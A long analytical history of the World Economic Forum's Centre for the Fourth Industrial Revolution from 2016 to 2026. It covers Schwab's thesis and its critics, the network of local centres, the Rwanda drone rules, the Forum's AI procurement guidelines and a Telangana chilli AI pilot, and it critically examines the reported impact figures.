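# The World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution: A History, 2016 to 2026

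## The idea of a fourth industrial revolution and the opening in San Francisco

The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution is a technology policy programme of the World Economic Forum, the Geneva foundation that runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders at Davos. The Forum announced the Centre in October 2016 and opened it in San Francisco in March 2017. Its staff bring together companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to draft rules for new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), drones and autonomous vehicles. By 2026 it had been renamed the Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation, and a network of locally run centres had developed around it.

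Klaus Schwab, a German business theorist, founded the Forum in 1971. The Forum calls itself an international organisation, but the rules it drafts bind nobody until a government enacts them or a company agrees to follow them. Its money comes largely from member companies. Lashinsky (2016), in *Welcome to the Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a column for the business magazine Fortune, described the Forum as a convener of academics, officials and technologists, and of the business leaders "who pay for its activities". The Centre proposed to help write the rules for some of the industries that fund the Forum.

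### Schwab's thesis

The Centre's name comes from an argument about history that Schwab (2015) made in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an essay for the journal Foreign Affairs. He wrote that the world was on the brink of a technological revolution and that every part of society had to share in the response. A book with the same title followed in time for Davos in January 2016 and served as a primer on that year's theme, "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution". Earlier Davos themes had usually been too vague to mean much, according to Fortune (2016).

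Schwab (2016), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, the book, counts three earlier industrial revolutions. Steam power and the railways brought mechanical production between about 1760 and 1840. Electricity and the assembly line brought mass production in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. From the 1960s semiconductors, mainframes, personal computers and eventually the internet produced what most people call the digital revolution. The fourth, on Schwab's account, began around the turn of this century with mobile internet, small cheap sensors and machine learning. He adds gene sequencing, nanotechnology, renewable energy and quantum computing, since what defines the period for him is the "fusion" of technologies across the physical, digital and biological domains. (Schwab later moved on to another label, the "Intelligent Age", before leaving the Forum.)

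Schwab knew that some academics would consider these changes part of the third industrial revolution, and he gave three reasons for calling them a fourth. He argued that they were advancing at an exponential pace, while earlier revolutions had advanced at a linear one. He also argued that they combined many technologies at once and affected human identity as well as production. His third reason was that they were transforming whole systems across countries, companies and industries.

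Readers often confuse the idea with Industrie 4.0, a German government programme to digitise manufacturing whose name dates from the Hannover trade fair of 2011. Schwab acknowledges the German term and treats its "smart factories" as one part of a wider change. Thomas Philbeck and Nicholas Davis, two members of the Forum's staff, make the same distinction in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019). They write that Industrie 4.0 concerns productivity and organisation in manufacturing, while Schwab's phrase also covers politics, employment, the environment and the balance of power between states. Evidence that factories are digitising therefore supports the German idea but has no bearing on most of Schwab's.

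### Is it a fourth revolution?

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer and adviser to the European Union, was an early critic. *The 2016 World Economic Forum Misfires With Its Fourth Industrial Revolution Theme*, which he published just before the Davos meeting, accepted most of Schwab's description of what digital technology was doing but rejected calling it a fourth revolution. Rifkin had a stake in the question, having already published a book called *The Third Industrial Revolution*, but his arguments can be judged separately from that. He first disputed that the blurring of the physical, the digital and the biological was new, and then answered Schwab's three reasons together.

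Speed is the weakest of those reasons. Rifkin points out that computer chips had been doubling in capacity and halving in cost for decades, so exponential change was normal for the digital revolution and did not show that it had ended. Rapid change was not unique to computing either, since by his reckoning the first industrial revolution turned a largely agricultural society into an industrial one in under forty years. Schwab contrasts the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, with the internet, which spread across the globe in less than a decade. His own chronology places the internet in the third revolution, so the comparison shows only that the digital revolution was fast, which Rifkin did not dispute.

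A forecast used to promote Schwab's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* overestimated the speed of change. The publisher's description of the book, citing Forum data, said that one in ten cars on US roads would be driverless by 2025. The data came from a survey of more than 800 executives and experts, all from the information and communications industry, about the changes they expected by that year. Driverless taxis did carry passengers in several American cities by 2025, but they were a tiny fraction of the cars on the road.

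The argument from breadth is harder to dismiss. Rifkin answers that digital technology reduces sounds, images, objects and organisms to information and links them in networks, so it inherently blurs the line between the physical, the digital and the biological, and had been doing so for years. Schwab comes close to conceding this when he writes that digital power makes possible every innovation in his chapter on technology, including gene sequencing. Each of his first three revolutions has its own core technology, but the fourth is a combination of technologies that depend on the core technology of the third.

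Philbeck and Davis have the best reply to the charge that dependence on computers proves continuity. They argue that each revolution builds on the one before and takes it for granted. Computing needed the electricity grid, but nobody calls it a late phase of electrification. In the same way, gene editing, advanced robotics and neurotechnology form a new layer, which they call "epi-digital", on digital foundations. The argument is good, but it does not show that the new layer matters as much as computing did, which was still a prediction in 2016 and even in 2019.

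Some of the figures Schwab cites count against his claim about whole systems. US labour productivity grew by 2.6% a year between 2000 and 2007, but by only 1.3% a year between 2007 and 2014, when his revolution should have been under way. He suggests that national statistics may miss the value of free services, a point he takes from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, and that the large gains may lie ahead. Both explanations may be right, but the second turns his description of the present into a forecast. He also cites an Oxford estimate that 0.5% of the US workforce had jobs in industries that did not exist at the turn of the century, compared with about 8% for industries new in the 1980s and 4.5% for those new in the 1990s. Schwab reads this as a sign that the new technologies replace workers, but it would be equally consistent with a digital revolution past its most inventive years.

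Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, applies a much stricter test. In *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Moll (2021) takes his criteria from the first industrial revolution. He argues that new technology does not amount to an industrial revolution unless the labour process, workplace relations and community life change with it, and he finds no such transformation today. In *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’*, Moll (2023) disputes the claim on technological grounds alone. He surveyed more than 320 websites and about 150 journal articles for inventions attributed to the fourth revolution, and traced the most commonly named ones to their origins. Industrial robots date from 1961, artificial neural networks from 1957 and the internet from 1969.

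The older origins of these technologies prove less than Moll suggests, because a technology can exist for a long time before it has much effect. Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, half a century before the first industrial revolution is usually said to have begun. Moll also finished his article by July 2022, before ChatGPT and the spread of generative AI, so he judged AI by systems that later ones have far surpassed. His social criteria are the stronger part of his case.

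Moll also asks why the phrase caught on if it is false. In his 2022 article *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: A New Ideology*, he answers that it serves the people who gather at Davos. He reduces the rhetoric to a recipe: list between seven and fifteen impressive technologies, announce that they are converging as never before, predict the disruption of everything, and cite steam and electricity as precedents. He argues that this presents a troubled economic order as the start of a new one, and makes social change look like the product of machines when it depends on political will. He quotes the policy researcher Alison Gillwald, who called the idea "one of the most successful lobbying and policy influence instruments of our time". Other critics reached similar conclusions. *Repudiating the Fourth Industrial Revolution Discourse*, a discourse analysis of national and intergovernmental strategies,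 found that they leaned towards business. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Will Not Bring the Future We Want* objected that calling a technology inevitable closes off criticism of it.

Schwab is inconsistent on that last point. He writes that momentous change is coming "inevitably so", but also that technology is not a force beyond human control. Philbeck and Davis partly accept the charge of ideology. They admit that the term is "not especially academic in nature", leave the division of history into periods to historians, and call the concept a tool for prompting collective action. This defence is sensible, but it gives up Schwab's 2016 claim that he was "convinced" the fourth revolution would equal the other three in historical importance. It also means that the concept has to be judged by its use. The underlying disagreement between Moll and the Forum's staff is about whom the action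 benefits, and counting industrial revolutions will not settle it.

### From thesis to institution

The case for a new institution needed only one premise from Schwab's thesis, that technology moves faster than the law. In the "old world", Schwab writes, officials had time to study a problem and then impose a framework from above, but now events overtake them. His remedy is "agile governance": regulators should adapt continuously, run policy experiments that leave room for failure, and work closely with business and civil society. He does not simply want faster lawmaking, and even asks for more "space for stillness" in which to think. The Forum was still making the argument two years later in *Fourth Industrial Revolution Book Calls for Urgent Upgrade* (2018), which promoted his second book.

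Schwab made the case for the San Francisco office in a speech there in October 2016, which the Forum published as *We must ensure the digital revolution is a force for good*. He argued that norms for the new technologies were then forming, so all interested parties should be involved from the earliest stages, before policymakers had to catch up. He said this was also in the interest of business. He explained the choice of city by its geography and by the signing of the United Nations Charter there in 1945. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce and a member of the Forum's board of trustees, said the reason was that the Bay Area was the centre of technology innovation.

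Even if regulators do lag behind, it doesn't follow that companies should help to draft the rules. A government could instead hire more engineers, or give its regulators the power to hold a product back until they have examined it. Schwab's book reprints a warning from one of the Forum's expert councils that whoever has the knowledge to operate a technology also has the power to do so, which is a reason to be cautious about letting its makers help write the rules. On the other hand, the companies have the knowledge, and a firm that has helped to write a guideline may be more willing to follow it. Whether that outweighs the conflict of interest depends on who else takes part and who makes the final decision. In its founding announcement, the Forum named a wide range of participants, including start-ups, investors, regulators, NGOs and academics, but did not say who would make the final decision.

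### Announcement and opening

The Forum announced the Centre on 10 October 2016 at an event in the Presidio, a former army base near the Golden Gate Bridge where the Centre would have its offices. More than 200 guests were due to attend. Benioff shared the panel with Penny Pritzker, the US Secretary of Commerce, and executives from the health company Kaiser Permanente and the oil company Chevron. The World Economic Forum's press release, *New Forum Center to Advance Global Cooperation on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), listed AI and robotics, precision medicine, blockchain, civilian drones, autonomous vehicles and 3D printing among the subjects, along with projects on digital trade and the health of the oceans.

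Murat Sönmez, the Forum's chief business officer, was to lead the centre. He had spent 25 years in Silicon Valley, part of that time as an executive at the software maker Tibco, before joining the Forum in 2014. He told Reuters that many regulations were older than the internet and that "Policy-makers don't know what to do" (*World Economic Forum Launches San Francisco Tech Policy Center*, 2016). He expected to have 50 to 60 people working on about ten projects by the end of 2017. Lashinsky, writing a day later, reported a target of about 60 people within 18 months, or by April 2018. In both accounts, only half would be the Forum's own employees. The rest would be fellows and others from outside, including people from industry, so companies would be represented in the office as well as on its panels.

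Sönmez liked to call the Forum a "do tank" rather than a think tank. Lashinsky noted that the Forum was better known for talking and treated the label as an aspiration. The plan he then described was to do research and make recommendations, which is what think tanks do.

The Centre opened on Friday 24 March 2017 with a ringing of bells, according to *Why the World Economic Forum launched a 'do tank'* (Cheney, 2017), published by the development news site Devex. Ed Lee, the mayor of San Francisco, and Jay Inslee, the governor of Washington State, attended in support. Finance Americas' *World Economic Forum Launches Center in San Francisco* reports that the opening agenda covered the jobs of the future, the ethics of AI, industrial uses of connected devices, data flows across borders, civil drones, autonomous vehicles and the environmental commons.

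The Forum announced the Centre in October 2016 and opened it in March 2017, but many sources give 2016 as the year of opening. The confusion began with the Forum, whose October press release announced "the opening" of the Centre. A caption on its web version of Schwab's speech also says that the Forum "has opened" the Centre, although in the text below Schwab says that the Forum "is establishing" it. Later writers repeated the error. The National Academies' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), a summary of an American workshop at which Philbeck had spoken two weeks after the announcement, dates the opening to October 2016. Journalists at the time were more careful. Baker's *World Economic Forum Opening S.F. Center to Study Disruptive Technology*, a San Francisco Chronicle story from that October, said that the Forum "will open" a centre. *Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*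 (2017), an article in the trade magazine Smart Industry, reported on 31 March that the Centre had opened the week before.

By June 2017 the offices were in use, and the Forum held its annual Industry Strategy Meeting there and in a neighbouring building, with executives from more than 250 companies. The Forum also restated the Centre's purpose in *World’s Leading Strategists Meet in San Francisco* (2017). The previous October, the plan had been for the Centre to "facilitate the development" of policy frameworks, but now it would "co-design and pilot" them, which required a government willing to host each pilot.

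## How the Centre tests technology rules through a network of local centres

By June 2018, eight governments and 61 businesses had joined the Centre, according to the World Economic Forum's *Brazil, Denmark, UAE Join Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018). The governments were those of Bahrain, Brazil, Denmark, India, Japan, Rwanda, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom.

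The Centre's work is meant to follow a fixed order. Staff choose a technology that existing law blocks by accident or fails to cover, then bring the interested parties together to draft a regulatory framework for it. A government that wants the technology tries the framework in its own territory, and the Forum then publishes it, often as a "toolkit", for other governments to copy. For instance, when Azerbaijan launched its own centre in 2022, the World Economic Forum (2022) promised to share that centre's policies with the rest of the network.

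This scheme depends mostly on the pilot, because a government that did not help draft a framework has little reason to trust it unless it has worked somewhere. However, the Forum uses "pilot" for trials of both technologies and rules. Flying a drone over a valley shows that the drone works, but it is weak evidence that the rule permitting the flight was a good one.

### Rwanda's drone rules

Rwanda was the best-known early case. In 2016 the government and Zipline, a Silicon Valley company, began delivering emergency medical supplies to rural areas by drone, as Face2Face Africa reported. The Centre had not yet opened, and it began work on a rule for the drones only later. Zvika Krieger, who worked there, said that the Rwandans "came to us" because they wanted to lead the world in the technology, so Rwandan officials had found the gap in the rules themselves.

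The gap was in how regulators approve aircraft. Conventional drone rules specify equipment; they might require a particular component on every drone, for example. CIO Africa described these rules as difficult to keep current with new designs. A performance-based rule sets the level of safety that a flight must reach and leaves the operator to show how it will meet that level. The regulator then judges whether the particular drone is safe enough for its route and the people below.

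Rwanda adopted the performance-based approach in January 2018. According to All East Africa (2018), the minister responsible called it an "enhancement" of the country's drone framework, "developed in consultation with" the Centre. Both phrases describe the Centre's role modestly, since Rwanda already had a framework and the government remained its author. The country's drone rules now form Part 27 of its civil aviation regulations, according to *Rwanda*, a chapter in an aviation e-book.

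There is less evidence that other countries copied the rule. The World Economic Forum's *What the world can learn from Rwanda's approach to drones* quotes a technician at Tanzania's civil aviation authority, who said Tanzania had used Rwanda's regulations and Kenya's work as models. The Forum also prepared an Advanced Drone Operations Toolkit for Davos in January 2019, with case studies from Rwanda and Switzerland. It expected several Asian governments to announce that they would use the toolkit, which credits performance-based regulation with having "bolstered" medical deliveries in Rwanda.

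That may be true, but Zipline had already made about 3,000 deliveries in Rwanda when the new policy was announced. The rule could still plausibly change the scale of deliveries and how easily other companies could enter the market. A proper test would count licensed operators and accidents before and after January 2018, and compare Rwanda with a neighbour that kept equipment rules. Still, the case shows that the method can lead to a real regulation.

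The team behind the toolkit, Drones and Tomorrow's Airspace, was one of nine technology platforms that the Centre ran by about 2019. The other eight covered:

- AI and machine learning
- blockchain
- connected devices, robotics and smart cities
- autonomous vehicles
- precision medicine
- data policy
- digital trade
- the environment

The World Economic Forum's own account of the drone work lists the same subjects. Data policy and digital trade are fields of law rather than technologies, which suggests that the Centre organised its work around the gaps it saw.

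### Who hosts, pays and decides

The Forum has run only a few centres itself. The World Economic Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2022-2023* (2024), the network's first impact report, lists the Forum as host in India and Japan. The San Francisco centre was also the Forum's own office. These centres still depended on partners. In Japan, the economy ministry and the Asia Pacific Initiative, a Tokyo think tank, helped set up the centre, and Hitachi, Horiba, Mitsubishi Chemical, Salesforce, Sompo and Suntory were founding partners, according to the World Economic Forum's *Japan to Take Lead in Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018).

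Most centres are affiliates, which a local body hosts and pays for under an agreement with the Forum. Azerbaijan's centre is part of the economy ministry and was created by presidential decree. An employers' association for the metal industries hosted Türkiye's centre. A government-backed body in Dubai hosts the UAE's centre, which Dubai Future Foundation's *The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution UAE* calls the first affiliate in the Middle East and North Africa.

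The organisation that hosts a local centre need not be the one that funds it. Brazil's centre was a joint project of the federal and state governments and was based in a public research institute, but São Paulo's secretary for economic development, Patrícia Ellen, said in August 2019 that private money would pay for all of it (Informe Manaus, 2019). By 2024 the centre's partners included AstraZeneca, Meta and Qualcomm.

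A thematic centre focuses on a subject rather than a territory, regardless of who runs it. Telangana's state government backs a centre for life sciences, while Aker, a Norwegian investment company with holdings in oil and seafood, founded HUB Ocean, a centre for ocean data.

The Forum calls the network's members "independent". According to *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026), it offers them expert contacts, guidance and shared branding in return for a commitment to joint projects. In practice the host seems to decide what a centre does, and the agendas are largely national. Saudi Arabia's centre, for example, works to the kingdom's Vision 2030 plan, and Oman's works to Vision 2040.

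### Growth and departures

In January 2018 the Forum announced that the model would spread to India, Japan and the UAE. The Japanese partners set out their plan that month in the Asia Pacific Initiative's *Establishment of “World Economic Forum Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Japan* (2018). Japan's centre opened in July 2018, India's the same year and the UAE's in 2019. (The Forum has called both Japan and the UAE the first member of the network. The claims are compatible if the UAE's was the first that the Forum did not host.)

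The network later grew in batches. In January 2025 the World Economic Forum's *Three New Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Announced* (2025) announced a centre in Oman, one for industry and technology at the University of Pretoria, and one in Riyadh on the economics of cybersecurity. Five more followed a year later in France, the United Kingdom, the UAE and India (Onyeagoro, 2026). VivaTech, which runs a Paris technology fair, hosts the French centre, and Imperial College London hosts the British one. Two are in Abu Dhabi, at the Technology Innovation Institute and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The government of Andhra Pradesh hosts the fifth, which works on energy and cyber resilience.

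Not every announced centre opens. Rio de Janeiro's mayor signed an agreement in June 2025 for a centre on AI and energy. City Hall expected it to be fully operational in the second half of that year, but it does not appear in the 2026 report.

Not all centres last. The first impact report's timeline shows 19 centres joining the network, but ten of them are missing from the June 2026 map. New centres have replaced two of the ten, in Colombia and South Africa. The other eight have no successor on the map.

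| Centre | Host or founder | Joined | What the Forum's documents show |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | The Forum | 2017 | The Forum's own unit, later renamed |
| Japan | The Forum | 2018 | Not on the January 2025 list of members |
| Brazil | Technological Research Institute, São Paulo | 2020 | Ended March 2024 |
| Türkiye | Metal industry employers' association | 2020 | "Active: 2020-2023" |
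| HUB Ocean, Norway | Aker | 2020 | Not on the January 2025 list |
| Kazakhstan | Astana financial centre's Tech Hub, then Tech Garden | 2021 | On the January 2025 list, gone by June 2026 |
| US Center for Advanced Manufacturing, Michigan | Automation Alley, a business association | 2022 | On the January 2025 list, gone by June 2026 |
| Centre for Trustworthy Technology, Texas | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | 2023 | On the January 2025 list, gone by June 2026 |

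The Forum's impact reports give no reason for any of these departures. The Forum's *C4IR Brazil* gives only the dates, and its *C4IR Japan* does not mention an ending. Its *C4IR Kazakhstan* says the centre was transferring its work to Tech Garden, a subsidiary of the digital ministry, which explains a change of host but not the centre's disappearance. An undated Forum map still shows the Texas centre but not the Michigan and Kazakh ones, so the three probably did not leave together.

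One possible explanation is that the agreements run for a fixed term and some hosts do not renew them. The Forum announced a "renewal" for the UAE in 2025, and Brazil's centre lasted exactly four years. But this is a guess, and it would not explain why Japan's centre, which the Forum hosted itself, has gone.

The Brazilian centre tested a scheme to help small manufacturers go digital, first with 10 companies and then with another 70. The first impact report credits the scheme with a 200% return on investment within four and a half months. Brazil's industry ministry was to extend it to 200,000 firms by 2027 with the centre's support, but the centre closed two months after the report came out in January 2024. The ministry may have continued alone, which would be a success of a kind, but the network had lost the people best placed to find out whether it did.

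Two more centres are missing from the timeline. One is China, which appears in lists from the network's early years, including one in Informe Manaus and one that Kazinform published when Kazakhstan was preparing to join. The timeline includes centres that had closed, and the Forum's impact reports do not explain why China is left out. Beijing is on the undated map, but without any description of a centre there.

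The invasion of Ukraine explains the loss of Russia's centre. The Moscow centre opened in October 2021 under an agreement that a deputy prime minister had signed, according to *Davos freezes out Putin and Russian oligarchs*, and disappeared from the Forum's website after the invasion. In March 2022 the Forum said it was freezing all relations with Russian entities, as the Deccan Herald reported, and The Geneva Observer's *#89 The G|O Briefing, March 10, 2022* (2022) named the Moscow centre among the initiatives the Forum had dropped.

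### Counting the centres

The headline totals do not show this turnover. The total of 19 in January 2024 included San Francisco, South Africa and Türkiye, though the entries for the last two in the same report end in 2023. A year later the total was 24, according to the World Economic Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2023-2024 Impact Report* (2025). The press release of the same day lists only 22 members, three of which had yet to open. Adding San Francisco and Japan, which the release mentions as part of the network's history, would make 24, but the Forum does not say how it counted.

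The total was 24 again in June 2026. This count is easier to check because the 2026 report has an entry for each of the 19 existing and five new centres, which are in 18 countries. Only nine of the 24 were on the timeline of January 2024. The other 15 have launch dates of 2024 or later, though one of them, in Medellín, has the same host as the Colombian centre of 2019. South Africa's is a new centre with a new host. Most of the centres are therefore much newer than the network itself and have had little time to finish a pilot, let alone see anyone copy it.

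By September 2026, the Forum's web page *Explore the 23 global centres within the 4IR Network* gave a total of 23, one fewer than the June report. One centre may have left, or the page, which refers to 23 "independent" centres, may exclude India's because the Forum hosts it. However, the June report called all 24 centres "independent", which weakens the second explanation.

Pilots have also become scarcer, at least by the Forum's own figures. The first impact report gave the number of technology pilots across the network as more than 40. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network*, a Forum web page whose other totals match those for 2023–2024, gives it as "15+". The definition may have changed, but the 2026 case studies also suggest a decline. Only one of the thirteen describes a new law. The rest include training courses, a start-up competition, a database, industrial strategies and several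 reports, which may be useful but are not what the Centre set out to test.

### What the impact figures measure

The exception is Serbia's electronic sick leave system. Employees used to carry paper forms between the doctor, the employer and the state health insurance fund. The Serbian centre coordinated a law, its supporting regulations and the software. It consulted more than 500 people on the law and held information days for over 3,000. According to the 2026 report, the savings for employers are between 750 million and 1.8 billion dinars a year, or about $7.5 million to $18 million.

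The report does not explain the method behind this estimate of administrative cost, and the top of the range is more than twice the bottom. Across about 150,000 insured cases a year, the saving is 5,000 to 12,000 dinars a case, or roughly $50 to $120. The report also doesn't state how many forms and hours each case used to take, which readers would need to know to judge whether that saving is reasonable.

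The other figures seem inconsistent. The system reportedly handles 150,000 cases and 1.4 to 1.7 million days of sick leave a year, or about ten days per case, yet the same passage describes absences that typically last longer than 30 days. Perhaps the total counts only the days that the insurance fund pays for, or one absence generates several "cases". Either way, the figures measure how much sick leave the system processes and don't show its effect, since people would have fallen ill without it.

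It is harder to say what would have happened without the centre. The government's office for IT and eGovernment hosts it and would probably have run such a reform anyway. The centre may have made the reform faster or better coordinated, and drafting the law alongside the software was sensible. But the case study attributes no part of the design to the Forum or to other centres. It is good evidence that a Serbian government team can digitise a service, but much weaker evidence of the value of an international network.

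Telangana's centre ran a training course with the University of Hyderabad and companies that do contract research and manufacturing for drug makers. About 1,500 people applied, 140 got places, and the companies made 105 offers. The 2026 report gives a placement rate of 72%, or about 101 students, but 105 offers for 140 places is 75%. Perhaps a few students received two offers, or the two figures come from different dates.

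The error is small and makes the scheme look slightly worse. A bigger problem is that the 105 offers include internships, with average stipends of 15,000 rupees ($180) a month, and that an offer is not yet a job. The course also admitted fewer than one applicant in ten, and people selected that strictly are likely to do well even without it, especially in an industry that was already short of trained staff. A better test would compare them with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60% of those applicants found similar work in the same months, the course added about 15 percentage points, but if only 20% did, it added about 55.

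The state government paid 85% of the costs, and many of the students were the first graduates in their families, so the scheme may well have been worth the money, though the reported figures are not enough to tell.

### Who writes the rules

Harris Gleckman, a former United Nations official, has made the most sustained objection to this approach. In *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018), he argues that multistakeholder bodies lack the safeguards of public government. The convener decides who counts as a stakeholder, voters cannot remove the participants, and it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the result. Companies, which have the most staff and money for such meetings, help write rules that they will later have to obey.

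Rwanda shows why the objection matters even where the outcome looks good. Face2Face Africa wrote that under the new approach, companies seeking approval "would not be restricted by design or technology". Drone makers had good reason to want that. A performance-based rule also requires the regulator to judge the operator's own case for safety, which a small aviation authority may find difficult. The rule can still be right, since the same flexibility allowed drones to deliver blood to rural clinics, but a regulator would want advice from someone independent of the drone makers.

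The Forum replies that companies are only one participant and that governments make the decision. It presents the drone toolkit as the joint work of government, industry, civil society and academia, and Rwanda's government did issue its own regulations. This answers the crudest form of the charge, that companies make the law, but not Gleckman's point about selection, because a government that receives a finished draft seldom learns which options the drafting group left out or who took no part in the drafting.

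A framework on space debris from one of the Saudi centres illustrates the difficulty. The 2026 report records a "100% endorsement rate" among 52 participants from 11 countries and concludes that "global consensus is possible". The participants were invited, so their agreement is useful but does not amount to global consensus. The Centre for Space Futures, which the Saudi Space Agency hosts, convened the work, and the named collaborators included that agency and LeoLabs, a company that sells tracking of objects in orbit.

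The local centres differ in how far they fill their civil society seats. In the first impact report, all 15 of the Japanese centre's listed partners are companies. The Serbian centre's list includes a patients' association and an organisation for people with rare diseases. That centre was helping to draft a law on genetic and health data, which parliament adopted in October 2023. Patients had a direct interest in who could use their data, and in Serbia they at least had organisations among the centre's partners, though the list does not show who drafted the law.

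## The Centre's artificial intelligence work before and after generative AI

From 2017 to 2022, the Centre's work on AI governance consisted mostly of advice for organisations that buy or use AI. The laboratories that built the underlying models were a secondary audience. Centre staff wrote guides for governments on buying AI systems and for company boards on overseeing them. They also wrote guides to the responsible use of facial recognition and of chatbots in health care.

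Governments are large customers, which gives them some power over their suppliers. *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), the Centre's guide for public buyers, argues that public purchasing can shape a market in its early years, while the industry is still debating its own standards.

### How to buy AI

Many officials knew too little about AI to buy it well. According to the World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Public Sector Artificial Intelligence*, they tended to delay decisions or rely on a few suppliers they already knew. The Centre wanted to make officials both more careful and more willing to buy.

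Under the ten guidelines, officials begin by asking whether AI suits the problem and whether the necessary data exists. An initial risk assessment comes before the tender, and someone with the authority to stop the project has to take responsibility for the risks. In the invitation to tender, officials describe the problem and leave suppliers to propose a solution. They should also disclose known flaws in the data, such as historical bias, and ask bidders how they would deal with them. A team with technical, commercial and subject expertise judges the bids, partly on whether officials can explain the system's decisions. After the purchase, the supplier trains the staff, and testing continues while the system is in use because its behaviour can change as it learns from new data.

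The buyer can also pay for trials before choosing. In the British GovTech Catalyst scheme, one of the Centre's examples, five companies each receive up to £50,000 to build a prototype in 12 weeks. The best two then get up to £500,000 each to develop a product over a year.

How much of this checking an official needs to do depends on the stakes. A spam filter needs little of it, whereas a system for policing or child welfare needs all of it. The Centre pointed buyers to a Canadian government directive that sorts automated decisions into four levels, from those with brief and reversible effects to those with permanent ones.

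Fellows from the UK's Office for AI, the consultancy Deloitte and Salesforce worked on the guidelines with the Centre's staff, and the software company Splunk convened workshops. All three companies sell to governments, so Gleckman's complaint about companies helping to write rules for themselves applies here too. The Forum was open about the commercial appeal, writing that sensible frameworks could "open new markets for companies". Even so, some of the advice runs against suppliers' interests. The guidelines advise officials to require open licensing terms, so that they don't depend on one supplier, and to choose a bid without AI if it solves the problem better.

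Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines* (2019) reported that the UK would be the first government to test the guidelines. The World Economic Forum (2020) announced that by June 2020 the UK's business department and the Food Standards Agency had used them in purchases, and other departments had tried them in workshops. Dubai's electricity and water utility had used them for a proposal for a chatbot to answer its executives' questions about data. The Forum credited the British tests with improving the guidance and leading to step-by-step documents for departments. Its announcement did not mention any system that either British body had bought, rejected or changed as a result.

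The clearest effect was on official guidance. The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), published on the day of the Forum's announcement, credit the Centre as a collaborator and give much the same advice. These voluntary guidelines were still current nearly five years later, in February 2025, when the government updated *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2023). This policy note refers central government buyers to the guidelines and names the Forum as a joint publisher.

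It is less clear how much the guidelines help buyers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviewed 16 laws, policies and guides, including these guidelines. *Buying AI* (2024), its report, concludes that local government has no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. The documents used more than 50 terms for social benefit, 14 of them about fairness, and gave little practical help with tasks such as getting access to a supplier's data for testing. The British guidelines are mainly for central departments, so they are not the only cause of this gap. But councils run services such as child protection, which the Centre itself considered high-risk.

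The Brazilian centre ran two more trials in 2021, which the World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) describes. São Paulo's metro wanted cameras and sensors to predict faults in its tracks. It carried out Brazil's first algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of the harm a system might do, and appointed an independent board of specialists to examine the risks. The city's largest hospital complex had a more basic problem, because its data was spread across more than 60 IT systems. It created new departments and a platform to connect the systems. Together the trials covered seven of the ten guidelines, but not the one on testing a system after purchase, when many faults would appear.

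The same paper acknowledges that more evidence is needed to establish whether public purchasing makes AI safer or more ethical. It also reports that, of 44 AI tools in use in Brazil's public sector, public bodies had built at least 33 themselves and developed another five with universities and research institutes. At most six came from commercial suppliers, which limits what any procurement guide can do. The World Economic Forum recommended extending the safeguards to tools that governments build themselves, but in those cases a government has no supplier to bargain with and must enforce the safeguards on itself.

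### The chilli pilot in Telangana

In agriculture, the Forum's Indian centre went beyond guidance and helped put AI into use. Its AI for Agriculture Innovation programme began with consultations in 2020 and 2021, in which companies complained of unreliable data and the high cost of reaching small farms. In response, the centre proposed that the state government open up its data and lend its field workers, and that companies then supply the services. Telangana was the first state to try this, starting in 2022 with chilli growers in Khammam district. The Gates Foundation paid Digital Green, a non-profit, to run the project with three companies.

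The World Economic Forum's *Scaling Agritech at the Last Mile* (2023) describes the services. A WhatsApp chatbot sent farmers advice matched to the age of their crop. Soil tests took 20 minutes, compared with 20 to 25 days at a laboratory. Machines graded the chillies, which traders had always judged by eye, and an online marketplace connected farmers with buyers. About 7,000 farmers registered, but the advice was open to anyone, and some 17,400 had received it by March 2023. By then, 3,976 had used the chilli grading.

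The project's planned measures included yield, costs and household income, but the 2023 report has results only for take-up and prices. Later figures for yield and income are inconsistent.

| Source | Yield | Price | Inputs | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, June 2023 | – | 1,870 rupees ($23) more per 100 kg | – | – |
| World Economic Forum, January 2024 | +21% | – | Pesticide −9% | Profit per acre +18% |
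| World Economic Forum's *AI for agriculture* | +21% | +8% | Pesticide −9%, fertiliser −5% | More than 66,000 rupees ($800) extra per acre, "effectively doubling" earnings |

The two income figures cannot both be right if they measure the same thing. An extra 66,000 rupees an acre doubles a farmer's profit if it was 66,000 before, but raises it by 18% if it was about 367,000. Doubling fits the other numbers better. A harvest 21% larger, sold at an 8% higher price, brings in about 31% more money, which would double a farmer's profit if costs had been about 69% of sales. The 18% may come from a different group of farmers or a different definition of profit.

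None of these accounts mentions a control group or explains how the Forum calculated the gains. Farmers chose whether to register, so those who did may have been better off or keener to experiment than their neighbours. Pests and rainfall also vary from year to year, so a comparison with the previous harvest would not isolate the service's effect. The project could have introduced the service in randomly chosen villages first and compared them with villages due to get it later.

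Researchers have run trials like this on Digital Green's earlier video training for farmers. IDinsight's *Supporting Digital Green*, a review of the evidence, counts four rigorous randomised trials. The programmes generally improved farmers' knowledge and led them to adopt new practices, but the results for production and yield were mixed. The chilli project offered more than videos and may have done better, but the earlier trials are a good reason not to accept a 21% gain without a comparison group.

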